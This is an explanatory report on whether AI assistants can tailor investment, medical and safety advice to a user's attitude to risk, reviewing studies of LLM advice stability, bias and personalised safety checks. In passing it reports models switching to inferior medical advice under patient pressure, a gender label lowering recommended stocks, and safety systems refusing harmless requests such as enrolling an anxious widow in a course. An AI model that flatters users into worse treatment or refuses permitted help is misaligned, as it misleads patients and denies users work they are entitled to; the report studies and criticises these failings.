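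This standard measures whether a model's advice is consistent with its own view of how risk tolerance should affect a portfolio. If that view is wrong, the advice could meet the standard and still be poor, for example by recommending too few shares to everyone.

### A warning, more questions, or a follow-up

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that the client's answer is unreliable. Bakshi and colleagues added a sentence saying that about four in ten people choose a different statement when they answer again a couple of years later. This reduced the average change in advice by 4 to 9 points for six of the models but had almost no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol. The models mostly gave more weight to the client's age instead.

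The warning had the serious side effect of raising the average recommended allocation to shares from 4% to 22% for clients who said they were unwilling to take any financial risk. If a user with £50,000 said she wanted no risk, the assistant would suggest putting £11,000 into shares instead of £2,000.

Only part of this increase comes from the models misusing the warning. A client who picks the lowest of four statements is more likely to have understated her tolerance than overstated it, because there is no lower statement to pick. By Kelley's formula, the average true tolerance of people who give this answer is about 0.4 of a level higher. Under the models' own rules, that would raise the allocation to shares by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points, but the models added 18. They seem to have moved everyone towards a standard middle portfolio instead of towards what each client's own circumstances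 predict, as the formula does. Even if the models applied the formula perfectly, they would still recommend more shares to a client who had said she wanted no risk.

Asking more questions did little to help in this test, though it should in principle. The researchers gave the models the Basel and Berlin participants' answers to three further questions, such as how likely they would be to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund. The advice changed less between the two ratings, but it also differed less between people, so for most models it was no more stable relative to the differences between clients. It also became more cautious, by 6 to 12 points on average. The three questions were about specific products, which people may like or dislike for reasons other than risk. A scale with several questions about the same attitude might do better.

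The most successful remedy was a follow-up question. Bakshi and colleagues showed the models the earlier answers of 200 households, each paired with a new answer one level away. The adviser then asked whether the difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version, the client said she had misunderstood the statements and her earlier answer still held. In another, she said she had reconsidered and meant the new answer. A good adviser should ignore the new answer in the first case and follow it in the second.

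| What the model received | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Change in advice after a deliberate one |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers, with no explanation | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Both answers and a warning about reliability | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Both answers and the client's explanation | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

A warning applies equally to real changes and mistakes, so it halved the response to both. The client's explanation worked almost as well when the researchers put it in a single prompt instead of a conversation, so the improvement came from the information in her reply.

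In the experiment, a script supplied the adviser's question and the client always gave a clear reply. Real users may not know why their answers differ. Someone who sees her old answer may also repeat it to appear consistent, which would make her profile look more reliable without making it more accurate.

The experiment also treated the earlier answer as correct unless the client had changed her mind. In practice, the first answer contains as much error as the second. If a user overstates her tolerance in January and gives the same answer in July, an assistant that asks only when her answers differ will never question it. Follow-up questions can keep the advice from fluctuating, but they won't necessarily bring it closer to what she wants.

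### From changed advice to changed portfolios

Users don't have to follow a recommendation, so a large change in advice may lead to a smaller change in what they own. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 South Korean employees who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then saw either an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, though both models had received the same information about the products. Participants could then revise their allocation, and they received a bonus that depended on how the final portfolio performed.

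About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into participants' final portfolios. Four-fifths of participants revised their portfolios, typically moving about halfway towards the advice. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took but didn't detectably improve their expected return per unit of risk.

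If the same proportion applied to the models in Bakshi and colleagues' study, a 30-point change in the recommended stock share would change a user's actual share by about 11 points. If her best stock share is 60%, holding 49% would cost her the equivalent of about £25 a year on £50,000, under the same assumptions as the earlier examples of Merton's rule. Following the advice fully and holding 30% would cost about £190 a year. An assistant with permission to trade for her would make the full 30-point change.

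These costs are modest because they are averages over good and bad years. An error in the other direction could cost her much more in a single year. If she held 90% in shares instead of 60%, a 40% fall in the market would cost her an extra £6,000.

The calculation also assumes that errors in her answers are unrelated to the market. That may not be true, since the Italian bank clients became much more cautious after the 2008 crash. An assistant that acted on each new answer would have told many of them to sell their shares at low prices, and might have told them to buy again once prices and confidence had recovered. Errors caused by fear after every crash don't cancel out over the years, as random errors partly do.

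Nor can an assistant rely on users to notice that its advice fits them badly, as the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues showed.

### The benefits that don't depend on precision

Unstable advice may still be better than none. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated what would happen if people followed a model's advice from age 22 to 89. They updated the ages, incomes and savings in their survey participants' messages to match 1,000 simulated people, then asked GPT-5.2 for advice once per simulated year. A second model turned each reply into amounts to spend, save and invest, and the simulation added random pay rises, job losses and market returns.

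Nearly everyone in the simulation invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. By contrast, many of the real participants reported very little savings at any age. The recommended stock share averaged about 65% and declined after age 45, broadly as economic theory suggests. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

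The advice was weaker on finer points. It called for sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them, and it let portfolios drift with the market instead of restoring the intended mix. The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the advice in full every year, but Choi and colleagues' participants never did.

Most of these benefits don't require an accurate measure of risk tolerance. Advice to build an emergency fund, own some shares and avoid large bets on single companies is good for most people with money to invest, whether they would rate their tolerance at 4 or 7. A model can therefore greatly improve the finances of someone who has never invested, even if it is wrong about whether she should hold 45% or 65% in shares.

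*The Double-Edged Mind* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of this kind of benefit. In an online experiment with real payments, 374 participants had access to a chatbot, a keyword search engine, or no extra source of information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, but also more likely to seek confirmation of what they already believed. That tendency is a concern for an assistant that estimates risk tolerance, because a user who hints that she is nervous about shares and gets a reply that agrees with her may describe herself as more cautious the next time the assistant asks.

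Choukhmane and colleagues also found that the wording of a request can affect the advice a person gets throughout their life. Simulated people whose requests came from men had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those whose requests came from women, because the model recommended more stocks to them. To find out why, the researchers added a phrase such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the stated gender alone.

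Some of the differences between what men and women wrote may reflect real differences in what they want. The effect of the gender label is harder to defend. The same message received a more cautious recommendation when it was labeled as coming from a woman, even though gender is a weak guide to an individual's risk tolerance. Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence of gender discrimination in their tests, so the effect may depend on the model or on how the prompt presents the client.

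### What suitability rules require

The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, requires professional advisers to find out about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. The financial situation includes the client's ability to bear losses, and the objectives include her risk tolerance, so an adviser has to establish both capacity and willingness. An adviser who can't obtain this information must not make a recommendation. The European Securities and Markets Authority's 2022 guidelines add that firms must collect reliable information and check that it is consistent.

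In the United States, a 2019 rule called Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in the best interest of retail customers when making recommendations. Risk tolerance is one part of the customer profile brokers must consider, along with age, other investments, time horizon and need for cash. In 2017, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission suggested in guidance for robo-advisers that online questionnaires alert clients whose answers seem to contradict each other.

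Checks of this kind can catch a client who asks for high returns and no losses, but not one who gives a consistent set of answers today and a different consistent set in six months. Bakshi and colleagues propose that a suitability assessment should also report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again, though they don't claim that current rules require this. A firm could run such a test cheaply, since the main audit and its checks cost about $98 in fees.

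The European authority said in 2024 that investment firms remain bound by MiFID II when they use AI. It is less clear when these duties apply to a general-purpose assistant that isn't run by an investment firm, because much depends on whether its replies count as advice. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Between the Lines* that under US rules, investment advice and recommendations typically involve a personalised call to buy, sell or hold specific securities. They describe judging what counts as advice or a recommendation as inherently subjective, because it depends on the context as well as the words.

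A conversation can cross this line gradually. A user might ask what a share fund is, then mention her savings and her nervousness, and end up with the name of a fund to buy. Li and colleagues tested how well language models detect investment advice in simulated conversations. The models were considerably worse at detecting advice that emerged from the context than advice that the conversation built up to step by step. Suggesting 60% in shares is probably less likely to count as advice than naming a product, but models sometimes do both. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, 7% of GPT-5.2's replies mentioned investment products from Vanguard, a large fund company.

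Taking a client's risk tolerance into account helps make a recommendation personal. An assistant that asks about it, remembers the answer and uses it to suggest investments is therefore more likely to be giving regulated advice than one that offers everyone the same general information. A company could reduce its legal risk by telling its assistant not to ask, but users who wanted a specific recommendation would then be more likely to get one based on the risk tolerance the model assumes by default.

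## Can health advice be fitted to a patient's attitude to risk?

In *More than Decision Support*, a four-week diary study of 25 patients, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that the patients used language models to think through treatment decisions and negotiate them with their doctors. Medical advice is harder to fit to someone's attitude to risk than a portfolio is, because health has no common unit like money. The user with the bad back has to weigh her present pain against worse pain, weeks of recovery and a small chance of dying in surgery.

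### Decisions where reasonable patients differ

Two patients with the same back problem and the same surgeon can reasonably make different choices about an operation. Even if both understand the odds, one may accept a small chance of lasting damage and the other may not. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say that many decisions about patients who can no longer speak for themselves also have no medically superior option, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh, for example, a longer life against a more comfortable one. Cleveland Clinic's *A Window Into Patients Perceptions of the Risks of Multiple Sclerosis Therapies* reports that patients in a large survey varied widely in how much risk they would accept from multiple sclerosis drugs.

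Antibiotics are the right choice for nearly everyone with bacterial meningitis. The untreated disease is usually fatal and the drugs seldom do serious harm, so bold and cautious patients should get the same advice.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) found that models don't always keep recommending the better of two options. By the fifth turn of the conversation, they had switched their advice in 14.5% of cases under neutral conditions and in 45.3% when the patient preferred the inferior option. The figures were almost the same when a caregiver spoke for the patient. An assistant can respect a patient's decision to refuse the better treatment without changing its view of which treatment is better.

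### Two ways to value a state of health

Health economists rate a state of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. Two common methods for setting the rating are the standard gamble and the time trade-off.

In the standard gamble, the user imagines living another 20 years with her back pain. She can accept that, or take a treatment that either cures her for those 20 years or kills her immediately. The interviewer changes the odds until the user finds the two options equally good. If that happens at a 95% chance of a cure, her life with back pain has a value of 0.95.

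The time trade-off involves no chance. The interviewer asks a patient how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years with back pain. If she says 16, the value of living with back pain is 16/20, or 0.80.

She can give both answers without contradicting herself. Suppose each extra year of life is worth less to her than the one before, as with extra wealth in the standard economic model. For a γ between 0 and 1, one can write the value of t years as:

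value = quality × t^(1−γ)

The gamble sets the quality of life with back pain at 0.95, whatever her γ. For the time trade-off to match, 16^(1−γ) must equal 0.95 × 20^(1−γ), so her γ is about 0.77. She would give up the last four years fairly easily because they matter least to her, but the gamble also puts the first years at risk. If her γ were 0, both methods would give the same value.

Something other than a γ of 0.77 could explain these values. A patient who cares less about the distant future would also give up late years easily. Another might refuse on principle to gamble with her life, which would raise the first value however bad her pain was.

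The difference between the methods matters when the assistant applies the number to a risk. A value of 0.95 from the gamble means she would accept up to a 5% chance of death for a cure. An assistant that treated the 0.80 the same way would conclude that she would accept up to a 20% chance.

Even a small error in her answers can reverse the advice. Suppose her back operation either cures the pain or makes it worse, and on the gamble scale, where a cure is 1, she values her present state at 0.95 and the worse one at 0.85. The operation is worth having if the chance of a cure is at least (0.95 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 67%. If she had valued her present state at 0.92 instead, the threshold would be 47%. An operation that succeeds 60% of the time would be worth having on the second answer but not on the first.

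People also find very small risks hard to use. HCPLive's *MS Makes Patients Avoid Risks* describes a standard gamble in which patients with multiple sclerosis considered a new drug that could kill them. Only 16% would take it at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 41% at 1 in 100,000. About 45% said they were unlikely to take it even at the lower risk. Many in this last group were probably rejecting the idea of a drug that can kill, or didn't believe the odds, since their answer taken literally means that they valued the drug's whole benefit at less than a hundred-thousandth of the value of their life.

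### Do risk questions predict medical choices?

Because these interviews are demanding, an assistant might instead use existing information about the user's attitude to financial risk. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes*, tested how well this works by giving the same people hypothetical choices about money and medicine. In the medical version, participants imagined that a car accident had paralysed their legs. They chose between a treatment that guaranteed a slight improvement and an experimental one that offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of a larger improvement, up to full recovery.

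People who took the risky option more often with money also tended to take it more often in the medical choices, with a correlation of 0.34, and 0.33 when the researchers repeated the study nine months later. People's medical choices in the two rounds correlated at 0.46, and their financial choices at 0.61. An assistant would therefore predict a user's medical choices better from medical answers she gave nine months ago than from financial answers she gave today.

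Treating the nine-month correlations as reliabilities gives a corrected correlation between the two areas of 0.34 / √(0.61 × 0.46), or about 0.64, which is close to the figure from the Dutch self-ratings. The underlying attitudes are therefore fairly similar, but a single financial measure is a poor guide to them. In Xu and colleagues' task, the worst result of the experimental treatment was no improvement, so the task didn't test the user's willingness to have an operation that could leave her worse off.

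In the Danish study *Associations between patients' risk attitude and their adherence to statin treatment*, Barfoed, Paulsen and colleagues (2016) linked questionnaire answers to pharmacy records for 6,396 people on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. They asked participants whether they would stake an inheritance of 10,000 kroner on an even chance of doubling it. Of those who refused the bet, 82.7% collected enough tablets to count as taking their statins regularly, compared with 81.6% of those who accepted. The difference could easily be due to chance.

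Questions about health did only slightly better. Barfoed and colleagues asked three, and only one had answers clearly related to taking statins regularly. About 84% of people who preferred to see their doctor "once too often than once too late" did so, compared with about 81% of those who disagreed. The study may understate the role of risk attitude because it left out anyone who had refused statins from the start.

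Asking patients about their attitude to health risks isn't always better than asking about risk in general. In the German cohort studied in *Are health risk attitude and general risk attitude associated with healthcare utilization*, answers to the two questions differed only slightly in how strongly they were related to healthcare use and costs. "Health" may also be too broad a category. *Looking inside the lab*, a review of economic experiments, describes one by Arrieta and colleagues in which students chose treatments for patients. How much risk the students took depended on the medical situation, which could involve years of life or hours of pain.

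It is also unclear which treatment a bold patient should prefer. Boldness is a reason to have the back operation but a reason not to take statins, because the risk lies in leaving high cholesterol alone. Barfoed and colleagues cite a small study of multiple sclerosis, Prosser, Kuntz and colleagues' *The Relationship between Risk Attitude and Treatment Choice* (2002), in which more risk-seeking patients were more likely to choose no treatment. An assistant that assumed bold patients want more treatment would have predicted the opposite.

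### Do preferences last as an illness progresses?

A patient's answers may change once she is seriously ill. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients with illnesses such as advanced cancer and heart failure. Patients answered questions at least twice about matters such as resuscitation, where they wanted to die, and whether they preferred a longer life to comfort. In ten studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer at some point. Earlier reviews had found preferences to be stable, but those reviews relied on studies that measured preferences only twice, a short time apart.

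Among the 15 better studies, each extra interview was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their minds, while the length of the study had no detectable effect. Murali and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly dynamic, but random error could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a patient's true preference never changes, but she answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 15% of the time. She would have a 26% chance of appearing to change her mind over two interviews and a 68% chance over seven, an average increase of about 8 points for each extra interview.

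Error probably explains only part of the change, because some changes were associated with events in patients' lives. In individual studies, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards preferring comfort over a longer life, and those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. The second shift may be a change in risk perception. If a patient asks for intensive treatment because she thinks her cancer is curable, an assistant should make sure she understands the prognosis before recording her as willing to accept more risk.

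The wish for a longer life seems to be less stable than other wishes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* asked frail older people what mattered to them at the start of the study, after 12 weeks and after 24. Only 61% gave the same answer each time about whether extending life was important, compared with 86% for being comfortable. Part of this gap arises because nearly everyone wants to be comfortable. If people's answers at the three interviews had been unrelated, about 65% would still have given the same answer each time about comfort, but only 29% about extending life. Both wishes were therefore more stable than chance, and their stability differs less than the raw percentages suggest.

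### How well do relatives guess?

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate what she would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of how accurately surrogates answer. Across 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates separately answered questions about imagined illnesses, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

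Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Most people agree about extreme cases, such as a permanent coma, so one can predict many answers without knowing the person.

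A later review of dementia care, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found similar results overall. Surrogates' median accuracy was 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. The evidence on whether conversation improves accuracy was less discouraging than in the earlier review. In one study of 300 pairs, surrogates were more accurate if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail, but a study of 2,750 pairs found no reduction in errors.

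People may mispredict others' wishes partly because they assume others share their own. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partners to decide much as they would themselves. None of these studies isolates attitude to risk, since a patient may refuse resuscitation because she dislikes the odds or because she couldn't bear the life that might follow.

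### A model of the patient

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a more detailed version of the simple rule. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical illnesses, then use the answers and facts such as age and gender to predict what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that a prediction based on other people's preferences doesn't respect the patient's own values.

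Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing a language model trained further on material from the patient. This could include her emails, health records, past treatment decisions and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. The model would predict her choice and estimate how certain she was and how much she would want her family involved. Earp and colleagues intend it to support relatives and doctors, and would ideally get the patient's permission while she can still give it.

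In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues answer the main criticisms. One is that social media posts show a curated version of a person. They reply that people also present themselves favourably when they plan their care with a doctor, and that a model could use other sources. They add that the model could run on a local computer to protect privacy. Another criticism is that respecting a patient means understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether she would want treatment is still useful, even if nobody knows why.

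The critics Starke and Jox raised a more serious worry, that the model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better training could fix. But the digital twins described earlier had hundreds of answers from each person, and almost all the twins still accepted a vaccine that nearly half of the people refused. Those twins were given the answers as input rather than trained on them, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that the problem is real.

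In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that using a model to predict what a patient would have wanted faces a dilemma. If the patient's records contain evidence of her wishes, her family can read it directly, with more context than a model would preserve. If they don't, the model can only make a plausible guess from what other people want. Earp and colleagues imagine an example of the first case, in which a model cites an old email from a man who wrote that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. If Marchegiani is right, the family mainly needs the email. The argument is less convincing when the evidence consists of many hints, none of which settles the matter alone. A model could in principle combine them better than a grieving relative, but nobody has yet shown that it can.

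By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested a prototype. The closest test came from a team that included their critics. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from the kind of data in health records, and one that added personal preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes better than the participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. The comparison is encouraging, but as with the digital twins, accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model has learned about individuals.

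The same caution applies to language models. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A follow-up project, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, notes that the 70% figure came from data in which people had similar preferences, and that it is still unclear whether models can predict how individuals differ.

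Families might accept a tool that predicts a patient's preferences if they kept control of it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea but wanted surrogates to decide how to use the predictions.

### An agent that the patient trains herself

A patient who can still make decisions could train an AI agent and correct it. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* with 15 people aged 41 to 68 in Singapore. Participants described their preferences to an agent built on GPT-4o, then considered five stages of illness, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. At each stage, the agent decided whether they would want resuscitation. Participants agreed with 65 of its 75 decisions (86.7%).

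This result isn't comparable with the 68% for surrogates, because the agent had just received the participants' preferences, while the surrogates had to predict answers they hadn't seen. Some of the decisions were also easy, since doctors would normally resuscitate someone with a treatable infection. Participants suggested several roles for the agent, including a tool for thinking through scenarios and a proxy whose decisions need a person's approval.

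### What models do with a stated attitude to risk

Even if a patient states her attitude to risk clearly, a model may not use it much. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases based on the records of American Medicaid patients, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case had 13 versions. One stated no preference, and the others each added a sentence from the patient, such as one about accepting risk, avoiding risk, or valuing quality of life over length. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

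| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points |

The models acknowledged the patient's values every time she stated any, but their ratings moved by only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match the paper's index. Statements about risk tolerance shifted the ratings most, by about 1.2 points on average. When the patient stated no preference, the most and least aggressive models differed by 1.5 points, so her choice of model could matter as much as what she said about risk.

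A modest shift isn't necessarily a failure. Some investigations of chest discomfort are sensible for both bold and cautious patients, and some preferences, such as wanting to make one's own decisions, don't imply more or less aggressive treatment. The scale also limits the result, because a model that starts at 2 can move only one point towards caution, which counts as 25% of the largest possible shift. A more worrying result is that Gemini 3 Pro moved in the expected direction in only 62.5% of the cases where Basu had predicted a direction.

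Basu describes the experiment, which had two cases and 104 trials, as a pilot. Each model answered each version only once. The models also rated their own advice, so part of the difference between them may come from how they use the scale. Basu also tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on a single case, and none had a statistically significant effect. The model responded slightly less to the patient's values when told to list them first, and more when told to score each treatment against them.

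A reply that mentions a patient's attitude to risk therefore doesn't show her whether that attitude affected the recommendation. She could find out by asking again in a new conversation, stating the opposite attitude, and comparing the two answers.

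## Should a user's risk tolerance change safety advice or an agent's caution?

A user's willingness to take a risk is a good reason to change safety advice if only she would be harmed when things went wrong, but a poor one if other people would be harmed too. When an AI agent acts for her, for example by booking a flight or deleting files, what she has authorised usually matters more than her risk tolerance.

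### Risks the user takes alone

The user choosing between the exposed ridge and the valley path will bear most of the consequences of a fall. If she understands how dangerous the ridge is and thinks the view is worth the risk, an assistant has little reason to insist on the valley. But the assistant should rely on what she says about mountains, because her attitude to financial risk only weakly predicts her attitude to risk in other areas of her life.

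A hiker's high risk tolerance shouldn't change how the assistant describes the danger, and it should change few of the precautions the assistant recommends. She accepts the chance of falling for the sake of the view, so checking the forecast, wearing proper boots and telling someone her route are as useful to her as to a cautious hiker. Her tolerance matters only where more safety would mean giving up something she values.

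The same reasoning applies to recreational drugs. An adult's decision to take one is a reason for the assistant to discuss how to reduce the danger as well as advise against taking the drug, but it doesn't justify omitting a warning that the drug interacts badly with her medication.

Some statements sound like risk tolerance but aren't considered choices. A user who is drunk or in despair, for example, may say she doesn't care what happens to her. This is a sign that she may be in danger, and an assistant shouldn't record it as a high tolerance for risk or take it as permission to be less cautious.

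### Risks that other people share

If the user takes her eight-year-old along the ridge, her own willingness to risk a fall doesn't show how much danger the child should face. If she goes with an adult friend, he has to decide for himself how much risk to take. Averaging their risk profiles would be a mistake, because if one is bold and the other frightened, the average would suggest a moderate risk that the frightened one doesn't accept.

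A user's risk tolerance should almost never change advice about driving, because a driver who accepts a higher chance of a crash to arrive sooner also raises that chance for everyone she meets on the road. A bold user and a cautious one should get the same answer if they ask whether they are fit to drive home after a night without sleep.

Almost every risk a user takes also affects other people. A fall on the ridge may endanger rescuers, and a parent's accident affects the children at home. If any effect on others ruled out the user's preferences, those preferences would almost never count. A more workable test is how much of the added danger falls on people who haven't agreed to it. Rescuers have accepted some danger as part of their work, but an oncoming driver hasn't agreed to any.

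### When the same answer is safe for one user and dangerous for another

Research on personalised safety has mostly studied vulnerability, which is closer to risk capacity than to risk tolerance. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models on requests that are safe to fulfil for most people but dangerous to fulfil for particular users. Their benchmark, U-SafeBench, has 157 user profiles based on medical conditions and criminal records. In one example, a user with alcohol use disorder asks a shopping agent to buy beer. The model receives the profile along with the request, and only a refusal counts as safe.

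On average, the models refused 18.6% of 1,507 such requests. They refused 43.1% when answering questions but only 9.9% when acting as agents. They also refused 18.4% of 429 requests paired with profiles that made the requests harmless, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. The average model was therefore about equally likely to refuse whether or not the profile made the request dangerous, although the two sets contained different mixes of requests.

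The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made some use of the profiles. It refused 63.8% of the dangerous requests and 30.5% of the harmless ones. When the researchers asked it to start by listing what it should avoid doing for the user, these figures improved to 83.5% and 25.4%.

All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Refusal is also a crude standard. In one of the study's examples, ordering cocktail ingredients for someone with depression counts as unsafe, but many adults with depression would object to an assistant deciding what they may drink.

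*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money that contained no information about the user. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without seeing a user profile and once with one.

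| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 for health, about 5 for finance |
| High | 5 | 3 |

For the most vulnerable users, the rating of the same answer fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the user to each question so the models could adapt their answers. This raised the rating for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they were most likely to mention, probably because the two lists were nearly the same.

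The size of these gaps depends on the model that judged the answers. It may rate any answer lower when given details of a user's debts and illnesses, and the researchers didn't compare its ratings with those of human experts.

Neither study varied users' attitudes to risk, so neither can show how much attitude matters. But when a user with a heart condition asks about a steep climb, it is more important for the assistant to know about her condition than to know that she is bold.

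### Putting risk tolerance into an agent's safety rules

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PSG-Agent*, propose safety checks that become stricter or looser depending on the user. They list risk tolerance among the reasons why the same action can be harmless for one person and unsafe for another. Their system works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads the chat history and fills in a profile of the user, including age, economic status, health, personality and current mood.
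2. A second step combines the profile with the request and produces a risk score from 0 to 100. It then allows the request, allows it with conditions, refuses but offers an alternative, or simply refuses.
3. Further checks apply the resulting rules to the agent's plan, its use of tools and its final reply.

On a benchmark of about 2,900 invented requests, PSG-Agent made the intended decision 79.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o when it saw only the request. PSG-Agent failed to refuse about 38% of the requests it should have refused.

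Despite the stated aim, the profile has no entry for risk tolerance, so the system has to rely on related facts, such as wealth and personality. In one example, a user wants to put $5,000 into a "meme stock", a share that has become popular online. The system is meant to allow it because he is a wealthy finance professional who is conscientious and rarely anxious.

When Wu and colleagues tested the step that builds the profile, it recorded economic status correctly 37% of the time and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, 63% of the time. If the two errors are unrelated, it would get both right for about 23% of users. Some errors are probably small, such as recording "middle" instead of "upper middle". But if the system records someone who is short of money as a wealthy investor, it may let the agent spend her rent money on the stock. The later checks can tighten the rules, but they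 start from the profile-based rules, so they may not catch the mistake.

Adding an entry for risk tolerance wouldn't solve the problem, because a single answer is too imprecise. A rule that dropped a safety check for everyone who rated their tolerance at 8 out of 10 would drop it for many people who are only moderately willing to take risks.

Mistakes in the cautious direction do less damage in the stock example, because a wealthy user can buy the shares himself, but they can still be harmful elsewhere. In two of the benchmark's other examples, the agent is supposed to refuse to enrol a 58-year-old widow in a data science course and to refuse to draft a 45-year-old woman's resignation letter, partly because both women are anxious. A user wrongly recorded as anxious would lose the agent's help for no reason. Even when the profile is right, anxiety seems a poor reason to refuse to enrol someone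 in a course.

Personal information can also weaken safety checks that should apply to everyone. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless stored personal context can make models misjudge harmful requests.

### Should a car drive like its owner?

An agent could copy what the user does instead of relying on a questionnaire or a personality profile. Self-driving cars are a good test of this idea because researchers can record how someone drives and then have the car drive her the same way.

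*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2018) found that people tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they thought was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. Their preferences also depended on the driving situation.

A newer simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), found something similar on rural roads in different traffic and weather. Participants rated a replay of their own driving significantly lower than a more passive style, which accelerated moderately, cut corners less and reacted strongly to oncoming traffic.

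By contrast, *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites a series of studies in which drivers tended to prefer a driving style like their own. The finding by Basu and colleagues may explain part of the conflict. If people prefer the style they believe is theirs, they will seem to want a car that drives like them when a study relies on their own descriptions of their driving, but not when it relies on recordings.

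A person might want more caution from a machine than she shows at the wheel for several reasons:

- **Control.** As a driver, she knows when she is about to brake and trusts her own reactions. As a passenger, she has to trust the car's.
- **Enjoyment.** Taking a bend quickly may be fun for the driver and merely uncomfortable for a passenger.
- **Regret.** Some of her driving may be haste or habit that she wouldn't defend if she saw it replayed.

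Any of these would make her past driving a poor model for how the car should drive, even if her risk tolerance didn't change when she became a passenger.

A shopping agent could make the same mistake. A user who often buys non-refundable tickets at the last minute may enjoy taking chances, or she may just be disorganised and hope that an agent will do better. If she is disorganised, an agent that copied her past purchases would continue a habit she wanted to break.

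Even if a user sincerely wants a car to drive aggressively, that preference should have limited influence because other people share the road. It could affect how quickly the car pulls away from an empty junction, but it should not affect how much room the car gives a cyclist.

### When agents ask before acting

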